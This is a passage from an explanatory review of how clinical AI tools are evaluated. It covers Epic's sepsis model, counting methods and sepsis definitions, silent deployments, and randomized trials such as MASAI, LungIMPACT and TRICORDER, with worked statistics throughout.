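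Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and calculated the same measures three times, each time with an earlier cutoff for the scores. The earliest cutoff was the first sign that a clinician was treating or investigating sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

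| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in the period when a warning could have given clinicians new information.

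Reliance on clinicians' orders does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only predictions made before the first sign of treatment. Less patient data is available to any model early in a stay, and this probably accounts for much of the fall in Epic's model too. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and that of the simple model by 0.09, so the effect of the orders may be closer to the difference, 0.06.

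The method may also have lowered the model's measured accuracy. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score recorded before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the definition a median of five hours after admission, whereas patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score. The AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.47 therefore partly reflect how long the two groups were observed, although this doesn't make version 1 a good early warning.

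### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic's new version addressed several of these criticisms. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

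The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest test of version 2 described here, with 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both this study and the critical 2021 one. All four systems had trained the model on their own records before switching it on. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and signs of failing organs, and set each system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

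| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The tests broadly supported Epic's claimed AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's result fell just short of that range, Oregon's was within it, and the other two exceeded it. Even so, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis. At Michigan, the percentages imply that the model flagged about 800 patients correctly and more than 5,000 wrongly.

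The two results are consistent, and Epic's own figures contained both. According to Dutta and colleagues, the company reported a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Sepsis occurred in only 2% to 6% of the encounters included in the four-system test, which kept the PPV low. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The researchers ran both versions on the same patients, so the improvement over version 1 is real. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's highest AUROC also shows that some hospitals could get the performance Epic originally claimed, though Michigan did not in 2021.

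Version 2 also depends much less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC dropped by one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For correctly flagged patients, alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

### The sepsis cases that the test left out

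The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the result of a complete blood count, a routine lab test, has not come back, because the scores are too erratic without it. The researchers followed this advice, so patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count had no usable score and were excluded from the analysis.

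This excluded about one in ten sepsis cases at Emory and almost one in three at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, which may explain part of the variation. If the excluded cases counted as misses, sensitivity would fall from 60% to the following levels.

| | Calculation | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 60% × (1 − 0.301) | 42% |
| Oregon | 60% × (1 − 0.154) | 51% |
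| Emory | 60% × (1 − 0.098) | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 60% × (1 − 0.200) | 48% |

Counting them all as misses is arguably too strict, since a patient who arrives with sepsis needs treatment more than a prediction. But a hospital that buys the model to catch sepsis in its emergency department should plan on these lower figures, because it can't rely on the model for the patients who deteriorate soonest.

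Two features of the study may have made the model look better than it is. First, staff were already receiving its alerts, which could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the outcome it had predicted. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts. Second, as in the Sepsis Watch study, the definition leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, so the test can't measure how well the model finds them.

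### One score per patient or every score

The same predictions can produce very different accuracy figures depending on how the analyst counts them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. They ran version 2 during 31,951 hospitalisations without showing clinicians the scores. Unlike the four systems above, Tufts had not trained the model on its own records.

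| Method | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| One score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Every hour of each stay | 0.62 | About 4% |
| Every hour, with repeat alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 | Not given |

Bayes' rule reproduces the PPV in the top row. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations, and at a threshold of 25 the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%:

PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) ÷ [(0.62 × 0.033) + (0.124 × 0.967)] = 0.0205 ÷ 0.1404 = 14.6%

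The small difference from 14.5% comes from rounding the prevalence. The model correctly flagged about 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged about 3,830 others, or about six for every correct one. A PPV of 4% means 24 false alerts for every correct one.

An invented patient who develops sepsis 34 hours after admission illustrates why the figures differ so much. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model produces one score an hour. The per-patient method uses only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins. The per-prediction method evaluates every hourly score by whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

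| Hours since admission | Score | Per patient | Per prediction | Per prediction, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | Above the threshold | Ignored | Six false alarms | One false alarm, then silence |
| 10 to 24 | Below it | Ignored | Correctly quiet | Correctly quiet |
| 25 | Above it | Ignored | One false alarm, as sepsis is nine hours away | One false alarm, then silence |
| 26 to 32 | Above it | One correct flag for the whole period up to sepsis | Seven correct alerts | Seven missed warnings |
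| 33 | Above it | Included in that flag | One correct alert | One correct alert, an hour before sepsis |

The model made one prediction, a correct one, when results are counted per patient, but eight correct alerts and seven false ones when they are counted per prediction. With muting, it gave one correct alert and two false ones, and gave no alerts during most of the hours that mattered.

Patients who never develop sepsis add to the difference. The per-patient analysis uses only the highest score from each of their stays, so someone who remains above the threshold for three days counts as one false alarm instead of 72. Their stays are also usually short, which leaves little time for a high score to appear. At Tufts their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

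The per-prediction AUROC is also a harder test because the model had to rank patients who had all been in hospital for the same length of time. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. The first calculation, two hours after admission, covered the period when alerts were most frequent. In those two hours, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later.

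Other teams' per-prediction figures are much higher than 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for eight hours. Both teams used locally trained versions, which may explain part of the gap, and the hour-by-hour averaging at Tufts may explain more of it.

The figure of 0.53 with muting probably overstates the harm muting does. In the invented case, the alert at hour 25 counts as false because it came nine hours before sepsis instead of eight. A nurse who saw it and kept watching the patient would have had a useful warning, and muting the later alerts would have done no harm. Muting is dangerous if staff dismiss the early alert and then get no further alerts as the patient gets worse.

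Which way of counting is right depends on the purpose. A hospital putting high-risk patients on a watch list needs to know how many of them will develop sepsis at some point in their stay. Wong and colleagues found that, on that basis, staff would have to evaluate four to eight alerts for each correct one. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor immediately needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. For a 12-hour period, the number of alerts per correct one rose to between 21 and 35. Simulated muting reduced alerts at all four systems, but the share of false ones remained high.

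### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues evaluated the same model scores for the same patients, changing only the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained version 2 of the model in silent mode at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, during 198,494 encounters in 2024. Clinicians never saw the scores, so alerts could not have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics.

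| | Adult Sepsis Event | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | CDC surveillance | Research and model development | Medicare's measure of hospital quality |
| Event that sets the onset | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 3,881 | 5,832 | 2,366 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 1.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours |
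| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 5.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this product with an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94, depending on how sepsis onset is defined. The AUROC is higher when the definition places onset later, perhaps because more test results are available by then. SEP-1 also relies on abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, which are among the model's inputs. Despite the high AUROC under SEP-1, the alerts were no better, because only 1.2% of encounters met that definition and so about 93% of the flags were false.

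The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the choice of definition. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Many such patients, such as those with a sprained ankle, are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. At the best-balanced threshold for this group, the model caught 69% of the sepsis cases, but it flagged more than a third of the patients and was wrong about four in five of those it flagged.

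The same effect may help explain why MetroHealth and Emory, where the typical patient stayed only a few hours, had the highest AUROCs of the four health systems. The effect also makes version 1's AUROC of 0.63 a poor baseline for version 2, because the 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test of whether the model predicts sepsis before clinicians act. Using only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not change the Sepsis-3 result. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude in the paper's discussion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate figure.

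That figure may mean that the model had been drawing on doctors' decisions to measure lactate, which are a sign of suspicion. But the average precision of the alerts across thresholds rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction left a sicker group of patients. Such patients are harder to tell apart, which could also explain the figure. At the four health systems, the AUROC before the first lactate order stayed between 0.81 and 0.90. Version 2 seems able to identify many patients before clinicians act, which version 1 could not do at Michigan, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

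### Epic's other predictive tools

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, averaged the results of 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget reported on their 2026 meta-analysis in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

| Epic model | What it predicts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on a ward | 0.79 |
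| End-of-Life Care Index | Need for end-of-life care | 0.76 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's reported figures. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, each average was below the lower bound of Epic's confidence interval.

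Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that independent researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. It also said it already advises customers to validate and adapt its models locally. The reply is fair on sepsis. The 0.65 figure mostly describes version 1, because the Northwell search ended in August 2025, six months before Wong and colleagues published their results. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 that month, and the old figure is the relevant one for them. Epic's point about the sepsis model also does not address the findings on readmission or end-of-life care.

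### Whether an inaccurate alert can still help

Alerts with low accuracy may still improve care, because a false alarm may take a few minutes of a nurse's time and a correct one can lead to earlier life-saving treatment. The evidence on version 1 is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a prospective study in which patients received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their clinicians saw the alerts. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, saw no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death after their hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that comparison prone to bias, because it used billing codes to identify patients and because a hospital looking harder for sepsis will also record milder cases.

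*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis* (2025) tested another vendor-developed model, this one for children, in two emergency departments. Care was faster after the departments started using the alerts, which prompted staff to gather and discuss the child's condition. But the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported when the researchers counted an alert as correct only if it crossed the hospital's actual threshold in time to matter. Sepsis is also very rare in this setting, at 0.34% of visits, so even a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about 3% of its alerts.

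After the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first large dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner. They received antibiotics ten minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The 30-day death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be due to chance. The departments also recorded sepsis more often, and if the additional cases were mild, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

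## Prospective studies and randomized trials

Some hospitals compare patients' care before and after switching on a tool, as in some studies of sepsis alerts, but they can't separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period. Investigators can isolate that effect in a randomized trial because chance decides which patients receive care with the tool. Trials are expensive, so developers often run cheaper tests first, which can expose faults that a test on stored data would miss.

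### From silent deployment to a randomized trial

The first step is often a silent trial, or silent deployment, in which the tool runs on the hospital's live data but clinicians don't see its output. The tool has to handle that data as it arrives, including missing values and new file formats. Two of the teams ran silent trials on Epic's sepsis model.

*The silent trial* describes a model built to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. Its original AUROC was 0.90, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than guessing. If the hospital had deployed the model based on the original result, doctors would have received these predictions while treating patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format all differed from the original data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC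 was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate silent datasets.

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found teams vary greatly in how they conduct these trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes the method as useful but not yet standardised. A hospital told that a tool passed a silent trial therefore needs to ask what result counted as passing.

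A silent trial also can't show what people do with the output. In a single-arm study, every participant gets the tool's result, so investigators learn whether ordinary staff can operate the tool, how often it fails and how accurate it is in use. But without a comparison group, they can't tell whether patients fare better with the tool than without it. A randomized trial adds that group. Investigators can randomize individual patients, whole clinics or even days of the week, depending on how the tool fits into the work.

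### The IDx-DR trial and Google's system in Thai clinics

IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening tool, reached the US market based on a single-arm study. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs for the software after standard training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scans of the same eyes, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The study plan required this reference test for every participant, regardless of the software's result, which avoids the verification bias that affects many studies of stored data.

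| | Goal fixed in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the tool met both goals. However, the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly under the goal.

These percentages leave out people whose photographs the software couldn't read. It gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants who had a complete reference standard, or 96.1%. About a quarter of the 819 had disease that needed referral. If the same was true of the other 33, about eight of them had it, and counting those eight as misses would lower sensitivity to about 84%. But a clinic should send anyone with unreadable photographs to a specialist, and counting all 33 as referrals would leave sensitivity at about 88% and lower specificity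 to about 87%, still above both goals.

Diagnostic programs can be much harder to use outside a trial, as Google found in Thailand. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics that were using the company's program for diabetic eye disease. The program had been highly accurate on stored photographs. In the first six months, however, nurses put 1,838 images through it, and it rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Some nurses worked in rooms they couldn't darken, and slow internet connections delayed results. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for fear of sending them on a needless journey.

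The problems in the study came from the lighting, the network and the rule for rejecting pictures, none of which a test on stored images would have covered. The study didn't show that the program misclassified the pictures it accepted. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested the program prospectively in Thailand's national screening programme and reported in 2022 that it had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%.

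IDx-DR and Google's system now have more evidence behind them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists both a randomized trial of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore in the United States) and studies done after it went on sale. It also lists prospective studies of Google's system, but only retrospective studies of MONA and OphtAI, two of the products in the London comparison.

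In a trial reported in 2024, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Accuracy studies cannot measure whether patients complete an examination, yet a moderately accurate test may find more disease than a better one if many more patients take it.

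### Standards for planning and reporting

General checklists for medical research didn't cover details such as rejected images or the software's version number. Since 2020, groups of researchers and journal editors have published versions for AI.

| Standard | What it covers | What it adds to older checklists |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plans for randomized trials | The software version, how staff will obtain its inputs, what happens to poor-quality inputs, and how the output will feed into decisions |
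| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of randomized trials | The same details for the finished trial, an analysis of the software's errors, and whether others can get access to it |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early studies in live care | How clinicians used the tool, how they learned to use it, and any changes to the software during the study |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that build or test prediction models | Fairness between groups of patients, sharing of data and code, and patients' involvement in the research |
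| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how investigators prepared and divided them, and possible bias between groups |

The checklists govern what authors disclose, so a trial can comply fully and still have a weak design. None of the 41 randomized trials of machine-learning tools that Plana and colleagues reviewed in 2022 met every CONSORT-AI item. In 38 trials, researchers didn't report how they had assessed poor-quality or missing inputs, and in 38 they didn't analyse the tool's errors.

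Martindale and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2024. Across 65 trials, the median trial reported 90% of the items, although investigators said they had used the checklist in only ten. Many items are basics that any trial report includes, so the high median is less reassuring than it looks. The items that authors often left out included the algorithm's version and whether anyone else could access the algorithm. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the same software that the investigators tested.

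### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Unlike early computer-aided mammography, AI-supported breast screening has been tested in a large randomized trial, MASAI. In Sweden, where the trial took place, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. MASAI examined whether AI could take over part of that work without more cancers being missed.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to standard double reading or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also see the program's findings, according to *AI software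 as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If a tenth of examinations score 10, this system needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which is 45% fewer readings and close to the 44% reduction measured in the trial.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some were visible on the mammogram but radiologists missed them, while others grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds the number of women analysed, from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rate, which the investigators had published earlier.

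| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which investigators try to show that a new method is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as saving work. The MASAI team set the margin at 20%, so to pass, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates had to lie below 1.20.

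The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a standard approximation reproduces the published interval from those two numbers:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) = −0.129 ± 0.297

Converting back from logarithms gives 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. By the same approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, too high to show non-inferiority.

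### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction

A ratio of 0.88 means the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, and many reports presented this reduction as the trial's finding. The 12% figure appears in the headlines of AusDoc's article and *MASAI RCT* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

The 12% decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Its confidence interval extends to 1.18, and would have to lie entirely below 1.00 to show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of almost a fifth, including no effect. In absolute terms, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,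 a position paper by an expert panel that favours AI-supported reading, correctly calls the decrease nonsignificant.

Even a trial of this size is far too small to settle whether AI lowers the rate. If AI really lowered it from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, investigators would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly 11 times as many as MASAI had.

ScreenPoint also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). The same approximation gives an interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, so this difference could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues present the subtype counts as descriptive only.

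The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from extra detections at screening rather than fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%.

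Those extra detections are the trial's strongest evidence of benefit, but how much they helped the women is uncertain. Screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the others might have been found at a later screening, in which case earlier treatment may help. Some might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. Neither finding is conclusive, and none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

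Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science (*"A second set of eyes"*) that the interval-cancer rate is a very good stand-in for breast cancer deaths. If so, the result suggests that AI-supported reading is unlikely to cause many additional deaths, but it can't show that using AI prevents any.

A screening programme short of radiologists could still reasonably adopt the system. The programme would find more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings and no loss of specificity, and there is good evidence against a large rise in interval cancers. However, the result may not hold everywhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez accepts the 12% figure but points out that the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced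 radiologists.

### Faster X-ray reports that did not speed up diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial tested qXR, a program that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays and can move suspicious ones up the queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital groups. The investigators randomly chose the days on which suspicious X-rays triggered an alert for immediate reading. Whoever wrote the report could see the program's marks every day, with or without alerts.

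| Median time from X-ray to | Days with prioritization | Days without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, a clear effect, but neither main outcome (time to CT and time to diagnosis) improved significantly. The times to CT look long because they include scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among scans done within 14 days, the median time to CT was eight days in both groups.

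The trial was large enough for its negative result to be informative. It was designed to detect a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis, and the largest reduction within its confidence interval is 17%, or about eight days.

The likely explanation is that patients were held up by the wait for a CT scan, not the wait for the X-ray report. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to CT. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT the hospitals kept their usual procedures, and only 172 of 13,347 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray. Getting the report half a day sooner doesn't help much if the patient then waits for a scan. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals with such waits should not pay for the prioritization feature.

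The trial's interim results had looked better. AuntMinnie reported them in 2024 under the headline *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, a claim the full trial did not support.

The trial offers some evidence that the program could help in a different way, by picking out X-rays for a second look. In 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the program had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the human report had called it normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal. But following up every such disagreement would take a lot of work. The program and the report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of these cases recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.

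### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a brief heart tracing, then uses AI to check for heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). The trial included 205 British family practices with more than 1.5 million patients. It randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and staff training, and the other 109 to continue as usual.

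After a year, new diagnoses of heart failure were no more common in the practices with the device (ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This intention-to-treat analysis compared everyone in the two groups as randomized, whether or not anyone used the device on them.

News reports had given a very different impression. When the researchers presented results at a conference in August 2025, the Guardian reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. That figure came from a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who had the AI examination and compares them with selected patients from the other practices. In the published paper, this ratio is 2.33 for heart failure and 3.45 for atrial fibrillation. Eko Health, which makes the device, leads with these figures in its announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study*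 (2026).

Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, explains the discrepancy in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Randomization makes the practices comparable, but doctors chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope. The comparison patients only had to have had a face-to-face consultation. The researchers could link records for only about half of those examined. According to a comment on Lumley's post that quotes the paper, the examined patients were older and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but not for a doctor's hunch that a patient's heart sounds wrong.

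The research team blames low use. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Kelshiker said the device added steps to routine care and did not fit well with record systems, according to Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*.

The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. Doctors did 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, so they examined at most 1.8% of them. If those patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, total diagnoses would rise by only about 2.4%, too little for the trial to detect. But doctors mostly used the device on people with symptoms. If their risk was five times the average, total diagnoses would rise by about 12%, which is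 outside the trial's confidence interval. The per-protocol figure therefore probably overstates the device's effect.

More diagnoses would not necessarily have been a good result either. Digital Health reports that about two thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial in England in which Hill and colleagues used a model to identify patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation and invite them for testing. Among all high-risk patients, 5.63% of the screening group and 4.93% of the usual-care group received a diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. The rate was 9.41% among those who took the test. People who accept an invitation to a heart test may differ from those who don't, so randomization supports only the comparison between all high-risk patients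 in the two groups.

### Heart tracings and colonoscopy

Trials of AI that reads electrocardiograms (heart tracings) have had better results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that looks for a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The trial randomized 13,631 patients at a Taiwanese hospital whose doctors were not heart specialists. For half of the patients, the doctor received an alert if the program rated the risk as high.

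Within 30 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group, or about one more diagnosis per 250 patients. Doctors in the alert group didn't order more heart ultrasounds overall, but they were better at choosing which patients should have one. Among high-risk patients who had an ultrasound, it confirmed a low ejection fraction in 34% of the alert group and 20% of the control group. Death rates at 30 days were similar (4.3% and 4.5%). This is unsurprising because the program changed the diagnosis for so few people and treatment takes time to work.

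Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined this trial with two others, from the United States and Nigeria. New diagnoses rose by 36% (interval 12% to 64%), or one extra for every 204 people screened. The American trial had randomized care teams instead of patients. Patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction divides the sample by

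design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intracluster correlation

Ahmed and colleagues used an average group size of 503 patients and a within-group correlation of 0.0017. These give a design effect of 1.85, which reduces the effective sample size from 22,641 patients to 12,216. They seem to have overcorrected, because they divided the patients among 45 groups although their table lists 120 care teams. With 120 groups, the effective sample size would be about 17,200, so the true uncertainty may be slightly smaller than they report.

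The paper rates the certainty of the evidence for the pooled result as high in the text but low in a table. The lower rating is partly because doctors knew which patients had alerts. That matters less here than in most trials, because the program is meant to prompt doctors to look, and an ultrasound then confirms or rejects the diagnosis.

Colonoscopy has by far the most trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that several products raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma. The relative increase for GI Genius was 15% (interval 8% to 22%).

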